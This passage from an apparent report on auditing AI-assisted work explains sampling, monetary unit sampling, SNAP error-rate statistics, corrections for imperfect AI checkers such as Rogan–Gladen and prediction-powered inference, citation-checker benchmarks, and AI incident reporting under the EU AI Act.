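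The low percentage also hides how much the search missed. Sampling suggested that 1.37% to 2.47% of the original 19.5 million documents were relevant. If the midpoint of each range is right, the keywords had discarded about 40% of the relevant documents. The judge still accepted Biomet's approach because searching again would have cost millions of dollars for a comparatively small return.

An office that reviews only the AI outputs flagged by software can audit a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors it misses. Suppose reviewers find 300 errors in 2,000 flagged outputs, and an auditor finds 10 errors in a random 400 of the 8,000 unflagged ones. At that rate, the unflagged outputs contain about 200 errors, so the software flagged about 60% of the estimated 500 errors. With only 10 errors in the sample, the true share could be between about 45% and 73%.

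### Sampling by value

An accountant usually cares more about how much money is wrong than about how many entries are. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor therefore samples individual dollars and checks the invoice each one belongs to. This makes a $5,000 invoice 50 times as likely to be checked as a $100 one.

Suppose an AI has booked $3 million of invoices, and the auditor wants to be 95% confident that the total is overstated by no more than 5%, or $150,000. The zero-error rule gives 3/0.05 = 60 selections, which is one dollar in every $50,000. The auditor is certain to check any invoice of $50,000 or more, but has a 10% chance of checking a $5,000 invoice and a 0.2% chance of checking a $100 invoice. If all 60 selections are correct, the upper bound on the overstatement is $150,000.

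An invoice can also be partly wrong. If a selected $4,000 invoice should have been $3,000, a quarter of its recorded value is false. The auditor assumes that a quarter of the $50,000 it represents is false too, so the best estimate of the error in the whole set is $12,500. The upper bound rises by more than $12,500, to about $172,000, because finding one error makes it more likely that there are others.

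The European Court of Auditors, which examines the European Union's spending, uses monetary unit sampling to choose which payments to audit. It estimated an error rate of 5.6% for spending from the EU budget in 2023, well above the 2% it treats as serious. That rate is a share of the money spent, so the share of payments with an error could be much higher or lower.

The method is bad at catching amounts entered too low. If the AI enters a $9,000 bill as $90, the bill's chance of selection falls from 18% to about 0.2%, and a bill that the AI never entered has no chance. The method would also be a poor choice for benefits decisions, because a wrongful refusal pays nothing and would never enter the sample. To find missing bills, auditors start from outside evidence, such as suppliers' statements, and check whether each bill appears in the ledger.

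### Food-benefit cases

Like monetary unit sampling, SNAP's quality-control reviews measure errors in money, but states sample households rather than dollars. According to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, state auditors re-examine each sampled household's file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. USDA then re-reviews some of the same cases. It uses regression, a statistical method, to adjust the states' findings based on the federal ones, as USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains.

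For the 2023 fiscal year, states completed 45,909 reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and USDA re-reviewed 17,311 of them. SNAP served about 22 million households a month, so states checked roughly one monthly payment in 5,800. The official payment error rate was 11.68%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.2% to 12.2%.

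This rate adds overpayments (10.03% of benefits) to underpayments (1.64%) and leaves out errors below $54. The share of households with a wrong payment was higher, at about 16%. Reviewers traced only 57% of the errors to the agency and most of the rest to the household, so the rate doesn't measure officials' mistakes alone. An office auditing AI-drafted decisions would also need to record what caused each error.

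The payment error rate does not cover wrongful refusals, which are counted only in a separate sample of negative cases, where the state turned a household away or cut off its benefits. In 2023 that sample had an error rate of 44.52%. The figure includes procedural errors, so some of the households affected may have had no right to benefits. But the sample also covers households that never appealed, so it can reveal errors that are missing from appeal records.

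The latest national SNAP payment error rate, for fiscal 2025, is 10.62%, which USDA (2026) equates to $10.1 billion in wrong payments. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, estimate that the audits cost far less, about $100 million a year, which works out at around $2,200 per case reviewed.

State rates are much less precise than the national rate, with an average standard error of about 1.1 points. Precision depends on the number of reviews, and the eCFR sets the same target of 400 federal re-reviews for every state with 60,000 or more cases, so large states have little advantage. Texas has four times as many SNAP households as Wisconsin, but their standard errors in 2023 were almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.57 points.

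This imprecision matters because, from October 2027, a new law will make states pay a share of the cost of benefits based on their error rates. A state with an error rate from 8% to just under 10% will owe 10% of the cost, and a state at 10% or more will generally owe 15%. Illinois had a measured rate of 9.91% in 2023, with an interval from about 8% to 12%. On that year's benefits, it would owe about $450 million at that rate and about $680 million if the rate were a tenth of a point higher. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate a 51% chance of the smaller charge and a 46% chance of the larger one.

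They oppose the law, but their statistical argument rests on USDA's own standard errors and seems right. An older system of penalties, still in force, allows for sampling error by requiring 95% confidence that a state's rate exceeds the limit. A firm that ranks its offices or AI suppliers by audit results should also allow for sampling error, or it will reward and punish some of them for luck.

### Errors that a random audit can miss

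A random audit is a poor way to find very rare errors, even when they matter most. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs $1 million, and one in 100 contains a mistake that costs $50. The rare mistake costs an average of $100 per letter and the common one 50 cents. An audit of 300 letters would probably find about three of the $50 mistakes, but it has only a 3% chance of including a $1 million one. An office would have to audit about 30,000 letters for a 95% chance of seeing one. It would do better to check every letter in which a costly mistake is possible, or to plant such mistakes and see whether reviewers notice them.

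Some errors can't be found in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. USDA records how reviewers discovered each error in the SNAP cases. They found only 45% from the case file, 35% from the household and 20% from other people or organisations. In Massachusetts they found just 13% from the case file. If an office audits AI-drafted decisions from the file alone, its estimate covers only errors that can be found there. That may be enough for judging the AI, which also had only the file, but it understates how many people receive the wrong amount.

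Errors with a shared cause can make a sample less informative than it looks. Suppose an auditor picks 15 letter templates at random and checks 20 letters written from each, 300 in all. If a template states the wrong deadline for an appeal, all 20 of its letters will be wrong. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of letters checked per template and r is the correlation between errors in letters from the same template. It is 1 if those letters are always all right or all wrong together, and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent letters that would be equally informative.

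| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent letters | Upper bound if none of the 300 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 154 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 18% |

The auditor can avoid this loss by drawing the 300 letters one at a time from the full list. The ordinary bound of 1% then holds for the letters on that list, even if some share a template. It does not hold for next year's letters if they come from new templates, because the sample may have included only a few of the old templates.

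Many of New Jersey's SNAP payment errors in 2023 appear to share a cause. The state's payment error rate rose from 6.24% in 2022 to 35.70% in 2023. About 76% of its 2023 errors fell into a catch-all category that includes arithmetic and reporting rules, compared with 14% nationally. USDA's report does not explain the rise, but one fault repeated across many cases would produce this pattern.

New Jersey also shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. The error rate reviewers found there was about six times as high a year later as in 2022. An AI supplier can change the error rate overnight by updating the model, and the Princeton drafting experiment showed that newer models are not always better. Williams adds that performance can change even when a model keeps the same name, and that an unchanged tool can start giving wrong answers if a court overrules a case or a legislature amends a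 statute.

A small continuous audit suits AI better than a large annual one. An office that checks 25 random letters a week will have checked 300 after 12 weeks. If an update raises the escape rate to 10%, the next week's sample has a 93% chance of containing at least one error. If the rate rises only to 2%, the chance is 40%, so the office may take several weeks to notice. The office should also start a new count after each update it knows about, because 200 clean letters from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

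### Whether unique documents can be sampled

Williams doubts that sampling can work for AI-generated legal documents. Lawyers sorting documents for a lawsuit have a fixed set, so they can estimate what share of the relevant ones they found. A generated document is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a larger set. Williams concludes that "statistical methods do not apply" and that a judgment about one output does not generalize to others.

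To estimate an error rate, an auditor needs a complete list of items and a question that has an answer for every one. The items do not have to be alike. USDA can estimate how much of what it pays to households on SNAP is wrong, though no two households are the same. The 4,000 briefs that a large firm filed last year also differ from one another, but they are a fixed set, and an auditor can check whether each one cites a case that does not exist.

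The objection is stronger when an audit is used to predict future errors. Next year's briefs are not on the list, so last year's rate applies to them only if the AI, the tasks and the people using it stay roughly the same. The objection is also stronger for questions on which competent lawyers disagree, such as whether an argument overstates a precedent. On those questions, an audit can report how often a particular panel of lawyers found an error, but not an error rate that everyone would accept.

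Williams also asks for measured failure rates for each legal task. Calculating those rates requires counting errors across many different documents, so the objection can't be right in its broadest form. It makes more sense as a warning against judging a tool by one good result, or using its average failure rate to judge a particular document.

That warning is sound, because an error rate describes a way of working and can't show whether a particular brief is correct. Suppose an audit finds that 2% of a firm's AI drafts contain a fabricated citation. If a clerk who catches 95% of such drafts checks one and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it contains a fabricated citation falls from 2% to about 0.1%. Only a check of the draft itself could lower that chance. About one in a thousand drafts that pass the check will still contain a fabricated citation, and a lawyer who signs one is responsible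 for it, however good the firm's record is.

### A random audit of court filings

Nobody appears to have published a random audit of court filings in which researchers checked every citation. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026, but that study did not measure the accuracy of citations. Liu and colleagues checked citations in their Princeton experiment, but in drafts they had asked ChatGPT to write. Without an audit of real filings, researchers have no sound way to estimate from the tally of recorded court cases how many false citations courts receive.

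Such an audit looks feasible. Researchers could draw 600 briefs at random from public court records and look up 20 citations in each, for a total of 12,000 look-ups, compared with more than 8,000 in the Princeton experiment. If six of the briefs cited a nonexistent case, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 2.2%. In a court system that receives 100,000 briefs a year, that would mean roughly 500 to 2,200 affected briefs.

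Checking whether each real case supports the point it is cited for would take far longer, so the researchers might check only a random tenth of the citations. They could also audit briefs from 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, to learn how many of these errors people made without it.

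## Correcting for auditors who make mistakes

The margins of error for random audits are valid only if the auditor makes no mistakes. Auditors miss some errors and flag some correct work, so the share of work they report as wrong can be far from the true share. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 citations in a set of briefs are bad. An AI checker catches 84 of them but also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 good ones. It reports 579 bad citations, or 5.8%, when the true figure is 1%.

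### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An office that knows how often its checker goes wrong can work back to the true share. Let t be the true share of items that are wrong, s the catch rate, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct items that the checker flags. The share it reports is

p = t × s + (1 − t) × f.

Solving for t gives

t = (p − f)/(s − f).

In the example this is (5.79% − 5%)/(84% − 5%), or 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, language models that mark other work as right or wrong.

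They also show that the uncorrected figure is too high when errors are rare, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when errors are common. For the checker in the example, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 24% of the citations are bad. If half were bad, it would flag only 44.5%.

The correction works only if the checker flags wrong items more often than correct ones. Seven of the models in Panda's test of financial statements flagged every set, so s and f were both 100% and the formula would divide by zero. If s and f are close but not equal, the estimate becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

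The formula cannot correct for a checker that flags nothing, because p is then zero and the corrected estimate is zero or negative, whatever the catch rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by AI agents that carry out transactions, in which an AI judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. Its catch rate of about 20% was for patterns of defects, while the judge's reports covered single turns of a conversation. A law firm would mix units in the same way if it applied a per-citation catch rate to a count of briefs.

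### When errors are rare

The table shows how the estimate for the 10,000 citations changes if the office is slightly wrong about its checker. The true share is 1% in every row.

| Assumed catch rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated share of bad citations |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (correct) | 5% (correct) | 1.0% |
| 74% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 94% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 84% | 4% | 2.2% |
| 84% | 3% | 3.4% |
| 84% | 6% | Below zero |

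An error of ten percentage points in the assumed catch rate hardly changes the estimate, but an error of one point in the assumed false-alarm rate more than doubles it or produces an impossible one. This is because 99% of the citations are good, so a small change in the share of them wrongly flagged can outweigh all the bad ones. If 30% of the citations were bad, assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5% would only move the estimate from 30% to 31%.

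Measuring a false-alarm rate this accurately takes a lot of work. If the office tests the checker on 400 citations it knows to be good and the checker flags 5% of them, the margin of error is about two points, and the true share of bad citations could be anything from zero to about 3.6%. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 7,300 good citations.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates this limit. Its researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge which of 65,704 pairs of review comments made a similar point, after testing it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones (3.2%). The researchers therefore set the estimate to zero whenever GPT-5.4 called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. But with only 94 pairs tested, the true rate of wrong matches could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%,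 so low estimates are very uncertain. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating the result 10,000 times with different plausible error rates.

The false-alarm rate can also change when the work does. In the citation test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 flagged 25% of the correct citations that were missing from CourtListener, the free archive. Suppose a checker flags 25% of such citations and 4% of other correct ones. If 5% of the correct citations in a court's briefs are missing from the archive, the overall false-alarm rate is about 5%. If lawyers start citing more obscure cases and the missing share rises to 10%, the false-alarm rate rises to 6.1%. An office that kept assuming a 5% false-alarm rate would estimate that 2.4% of citations were bad when the true share was still 1%.

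### How good automated citation checkers are

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them bad. Most of the excerpts come from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are statements by AI models of what a real case decided, and a manual check found that only 42 were right.

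GPT-5, with tools for searching the web and CourtListener, caught 84.4% of the errors in the part of the benchmark reserved for testing. Its F1 score was 55.0%. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate/(precision + catch rate).

GPT-5's catch rate of 84.4% and F1 of 55.0% imply a precision of about 41%, which matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report. This means about three in five of its flags were false alarms.

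OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has since replaced it. The researchers later added a newer system, Claude Code running Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic has also since replaced. It caught 62.8% of the errors, fewer than GPT-5, but 76.1% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 68.8%.

| Error | Number in the benchmark | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
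| Mismatched name | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

In 37% of its misses, GPT-5 used up the 30 steps the test allowed before it checked the citation. Its catch rate could be lower on whole briefs, because the excerpts in the test had a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

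Neither precision figure would hold for ordinary filings, because the researchers set the share of bad citations at about a quarter for the test. The published rates imply that GPT-5 raised about 385 false flags in the test set. If each fell on a different citation, GPT-5 flagged more than a third of the good citations. The same calculation gives about 6% for Claude Code. At these rates, in filings where 1% of citations are bad, only about one in 45 of GPT-5's flags would be right, and about one in ten of Claude Code's.

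The benchmark's answer key also needed correcting. The researchers examined GPT-5's apparent false alarms and found that some were real typing errors in the original briefs. Others were debatable, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking" in a quotation, so the researchers made them optional. A checker gains credit for flagging an optional error but is not penalized for ignoring it.

### Wrong page numbers

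An earlier summary, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, reported that GPT-5 caught 18.2% of wrong page numbers, about a third of the current figure. It attributed the low rate to lack of access, since free databases often omit the official page numbers. That is probably part of the explanation, but models also miss these errors when given the page.

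*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave 13 models passages from court opinions and briefs, along with the text of each cited page, and asked whether the page supported the passage. (GPT-5.4 was tested both with and without extended reasoning.) The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma swapped in an unrelated case. When only the page number was changed, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. They tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the passage.

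The models also differed greatly in how many good citations they flagged. The last column of the table shows the share of citations each model would flag if 1% had a wrong page number and the rest were good, based on the results for court opinions.

| Model | Wrong page numbers caught | Good citations flagged | Reported share of bad citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
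| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 35.2% |

An office that switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-4o for checking briefs would report an error rate eight times as high, even if the briefs stayed the same. A new instruction can have a similar effect. Telling the models to check that the cited page itself supports the claim raised the share of wrong page numbers they caught in opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also produced more false alarms.

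Verma treated every original citation as good and every altered one as bad, but an altered citation may point to a neighbouring page that supports the same point. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with his labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

### Changing the standard

In the study of AI-written clinical notes described earlier, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. An AI model first listed 13,678 suspected errors in the 565 notes and dropped the ones it considered unimportant. Two AI reviewers then judged the remaining 5,898 under the strict instruction, and a third model settled their disagreements, which left 618 suspected errors.

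For the comparison, Fox and colleagues had one of the reviewers judge the suspicions about 115 of the notes again under the lenient instruction. The reviewer was to confirm anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspicions confirmed | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
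| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The instruction made far more difference than the choice of model, and adding reviewers made almost no difference. The instruction affected some kinds of error more than others. The strict panel confirmed 4.3% of the suspected cases of text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%.

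The standard also affected how the three note-writing products compared. The strict panel confirmed a share of suspected errors about 4.5 times as large for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, that ratio fell to 1.2, and the second and third products swapped places. The ranking a buyer sees therefore depends partly on how the prompt was worded.

The strict panel confirmed 134 of the 1,295 suspicions in the sample (10%), and the lenient reviewer confirmed 1,023 (79%), including all 134. Fox and colleagues write that "neither figure is the true rate". The Rogan–Gladen correction can't find the true rate either, because someone must first choose which verdicts to treat as correct. If the lenient verdicts are right, the strict panel has a catch rate of 13% and no false alarms, and the correction changes its 10% to the lenient reviewer's 79%. If the strict verdicts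 are right, the lenient reviewer catches every error but has a false-alarm rate of 77%, and the correction changes its 79% to the panel's 10%.

Two clinicians leaned towards the lenient standard. They judged separate samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. The samples included 13 suspicions that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians accepted all 13 as genuine errors. But one clinician accepted 29 of the 30 items in the sample and the other accepted all 16, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever they saw.

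### Telling the checker how many errors to expect

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* shows that stating a number of errors in the instructions can also change how many errors a model reports. The study used 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven language errors. The prompts either overstated or understated the number of errors in a passage by two. The average count from four GPT and Claude models was 3.3 to 3.7 higher when the prompt gave the higher number, which was always four more than the lower one.

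In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one when the prompt didn't give the number of errors. When told there were six, it reported the same one and added five false claims, four of them about spaces that were not there. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors when given no number and two when told there were two.

The number barely affected two Gemini models, but they reported too few errors under every prompt. Leaving the number out did not make the other models accurate, since GPT-5.4 then reported an average of seven errors too many.

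These were language errors in short passages, and the effect may be smaller for citations that a model can look up. Still, an office that includes last quarter's error rate in its checker's instructions risks getting roughly the same rate back. Correcting the result with catch and false-alarm rates measured without that number in the instructions would not remove the distortion, because the number changes both rates.

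### Mistakes in published AI papers

If people check every flag and remove the false alarms, the only correction left is to divide the number of confirmed mistakes by the catch rate. In *To Err Is Human*, an AI checker based on GPT-5 flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and people checked them all and confirmed 263. The checker also caught 60% of 90 planted errors. If it catches real mistakes at the same rate, the papers contain about 263/0.6 = 438 mistakes, and the checker missed about 175 of them.

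With only 90 planted errors, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which gives a total between about 380 and 530. The true uncertainty is larger, because the catch rate might not carry over from the planted errors to the real ones:

- Members of the research team had helped to write all five papers with planted errors, and a flaw that a paper's authors never noticed may be harder to find than one they planted.
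- The catch rate varied by type, from 66.7% for errors in mathematics to 53.8% for wrong cross-references. A different mix of real errors would have a different overall rate.
- The team drew the 60 papers at random, but only from papers in which the checker had already flagged a potentially serious mistake. Choosing papers because the checker found something favours those on which it did well, so its catch rate there may be above 60% and the total below 438.

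The selection also means that 438 can't be scaled up to all published papers. Across all 2,500 papers examined, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of these are real, as in the 60 papers, and the real ones make up 60% of all mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes. But people confirmed flags only in the 60 selected papers, and a smaller share of flags may be real in papers where the checker found nothing serious.

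*To Err Is Human* also reports that flagged mistakes at NeurIPS, a major conference, rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Applying the same correction to every year would leave this 55% rise unchanged. But the 55% figure is right only if the checker worked equally well on old and new papers, which the team did not test.

### Combining an AI count with an expert sample

An office can measure s and f for its AI checker on its own work by having an expert re-check some of the same items. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, s is the share of the errors the expert found that the AI also flagged, and f is the share of the items the expert passed that the AI flagged. Lee and colleagues propose starting with about ten items of each kind, then concentrating on whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

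For the 10,000 citations, their formula implies checking about 59 good citations for every bad one. Even with that split, 600 expert checks would leave a margin of error of more than two percentage points around an estimate of 1%. If the expert ignored the AI and checked 600 citations at random, the margin would be about 0.8 points. When errors are rare, correcting the AI's count can therefore give a less precise estimate than not using the AI.

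Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the expert's random sample as the starting point and uses the AI's verdicts to adjust it. In the version that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, the estimate is

y + λ × (p_all − p_sample),

where y is the share of the sample that the expert finds wrong, p_sample is the share of the sample that the AI flags, and p_all is the share of all items that it flags. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the AI gets.

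Suppose an AI checks all of an agency's letters and flags 11.6%. An expert re-checks 400 at random and finds 24 wrong, or 6%. The AI had flagged 58 of those 400, or 14.5%, so the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged letters than the full set, and 6% is probably too high. With λ set to one third, the estimate is 6% + (11.6% − 14.5%)/3, or about 5%.

The best value of λ is the share of flagged letters that are wrong minus the share of unflagged letters that are wrong. If 5% of letters are wrong and the AI flags 80% of these and 8% of the correct ones, about 34% of flagged letters and 1% of unflagged letters are wrong, so λ should be about one third. Setting λ to 1 would give a margin of error of 2.8 points, wider than the 2.1 points from the expert's sample alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that counts each flagged letter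 as 34% of an error and each unflagged one as 1%, then adds the average difference between the expert's verdicts and these values in the expert's sample.

The benefit depends on how closely the AI's verdicts follow the expert's. The table covers a hypothetical case in which 5% of letters are wrong, the expert checks 400 letters and the AI checks a very large number.

| AI catches | AI flags this share of correct letters | The 400 expert checks are worth about |
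|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1,800 |
| 80% | 8% | 530 |
| 20% | 8% | 400 |

A poor checker adds almost nothing, but it does little harm if λ is chosen well. You don't need to know s and f in advance to use the method, but the expert must be right and the sample must be drawn at random from the work in question.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can give biased results when the expert-checked sample comes from a different source than the work being measured. Suppose 1% of an office's citations are bad, but the office takes its expert-checked sample from a benchmark in which half are bad. The checker from the start of this section, with a catch rate (s) of 84% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 5%, would flag 44.5% of the benchmark citations and 5.79% of the office's own. With λ at 1, the estimate for the office would be 50% + (5.79% − 44.5%), or about 11%. The Rogan–Gladen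 correction would still give 1%, provided that the checker has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate on both sets. An office with its own random sample should therefore use prediction-powered inference, and one that has to borrow test results from elsewhere should use Rogan–Gladen.

For rare errors, it is often better still for the expert to check every flagged item and a random sample of the rest. In the example, the expert would confirm errors in 84 of the 579 flagged citations. If the expert then found one more error in a random sample of 600 unflagged citations, the estimated total would be about 100, with a 95% interval from about 84 to 171, or 0.8% to 1.7% of all citations. This would take about 1,180 expert checks.

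### When experts disagree

All of these corrections assume that the expert's verdict is correct. If the expert misses a fifth of the errors and raises no false alarms, an estimate from prediction-powered inference will be a fifth too low, and the data will contain no sign of the shortfall.

The result is worse if the expert and the AI miss the same errors. Suppose a set of drafts contains 60 visible errors and 40 omissions. The expert finds all the visible errors and none of the omissions, and the AI finds 54 of the visible errors and none of the omissions. The AI's catch rate appears to be 54 out of 60, or 90%, but is really 54%. Dividing 54 by 90% gives an estimated total of 60 errors instead of 100.

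Experts also disagree about what an error is. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling differences. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Verma's three legal analysts agreed much more, scoring 0.88 for opinions and 0.85 for briefs on the same scale, though all three judged only ten citations of each kind.

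Measures of agreement can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. All three of Verma's analysts agreed on eight of the ten briefs, but their score on an older measure was −0.07, which is worse than chance.

Reviewers who agree that something is a mistake may still disagree about how serious it is. In *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker classed 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious and the human reviewers classed 86, but only 62 were on both lists. The number of potentially serious mistakes therefore ranges from 62, if both had to agree, to 100, if either was enough.

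If two auditors disagree about whether a cited case exists, one of them is wrong, and a further check can settle it. But two careful lawyers can disagree about whether a brief overstates a precedent without either having missed anything, so there may be no single true rate of overstatement.

Suppose two such lawyers read the same 200 briefs. One finds overstatements in 20 and the other in 40, including 15 of the first lawyer's 20. The error rate is 10% by the first lawyer's standard, 20% by the second's, 7.5% if both must agree, and 22.5% if one objection is enough. Reading 2,000 briefs would make each figure more precise but would not bring them closer together. The firm can choose one of the four rules before the audit starts and publish it with the result, so readers know what counted as an error.

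## Incident reports and the records behind them

Few organisations publish random audits of their AI-assisted work, so the public hears about AI errors mainly when someone notices one and reports it. An incident report is an account of a specific harmful event or near miss, submitted to a body that collects such accounts. People complain to have a mistake put right and appeal to get a different decision, while auditors look for errors in files selected for that purpose. A person who reports an incident may gain nothing from it, because the report's main purpose is to warn others or inform a regulator.

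An error is reported only if somebody notices it, judges it serious enough, knows where to report it and is willing to do so, which may mean spending an hour on forms or admitting their own mistake. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 AI-drafted letters and 1,000 are wrong. Staff and recipients notice 300 of the wrong letters, think 150 are worth reporting, know where to report 50 and report 25. The agency then has one report for every 40 wrong letters.

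### Where reports go

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes combining mandatory and voluntary reports. The three best-known channels for reporting AI incidents work differently.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive to which anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other published source. Its website invites people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies, and editors then decide. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five conditions for inclusion: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. The editors record public allegations without deciding whether they are true.

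The guide gives a fabricated legal authority that reaches a court as an example of an AI failure. The filing may still qualify if somebody later corrected it, but a fabrication that stays in a private draft normally does not. Atherton and McGregor also class a study that finds a pattern without identifying particular events as an "issue" rather than an incident. A random audit showing that 4% of an agency's letters were wrong would therefore add nothing to the incident count, although it would be much better evidence of how often the agency errs.

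The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses software to scan news articles and group those about the same event. It counts harm to people's health, property, communities or the environment, as well as disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights. But the monitor only picks up events that journalists have written about, and few journalists will write about an invoice recorded in the wrong expense account.

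Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must report within at most 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

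| Channel | Who starts the report | Threshold | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a published source | A specific event with harm or a near miss | A summary and its sources |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Harm, or a hazard that could lead to harm | Groups of news articles, with counts |
| Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident | The Act requires no publication of reports |

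Authorities that receive Article 73 reports must protect trade secrets and delete the data once they no longer need it for the reason they obtained it. Researchers may therefore never see most of these reports.

### When the EU duty starts and what it covers

The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the same date for the reporting duty. In July 2026, however, the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), this law kept the general date but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as benefits and credit, to 2 December 2027.

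The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify benefits and credit systems as high-risk until December 2027. It did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since August 2026. Because that duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, the most natural reading is that providers of benefits and credit systems need not report before December 2027, though the Commission does not appear to have confirmed this.

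The Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its provider significantly changes the design after the rules start to apply. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that buys its software in 2027 and keeps it without significant design changes might therefore stay outside the reporting duty for about three years.

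Many drafting errors would fall outside Article 73 even then. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider describes, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging who is eligible for public benefits, scoring people's credit, and helping courts research and apply the law, but not bookkeeping or writing briefs for a law firm. If a general-purpose chatbot invents a footnote in a consultant's report, Article 73 doesn't require anyone to report the error.

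A wrong letter from a high-risk benefits system would usually fall short too. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) summarises the Commission's draft guidance on these terms. Under the draft, a breach of rights is reportable only if it is serious and affects many people, so one-off or minor violations do not count. Property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price to be reportable. One example of a reportable incident is when a credit-scoring system excludes people because of their name or neighbourhood.

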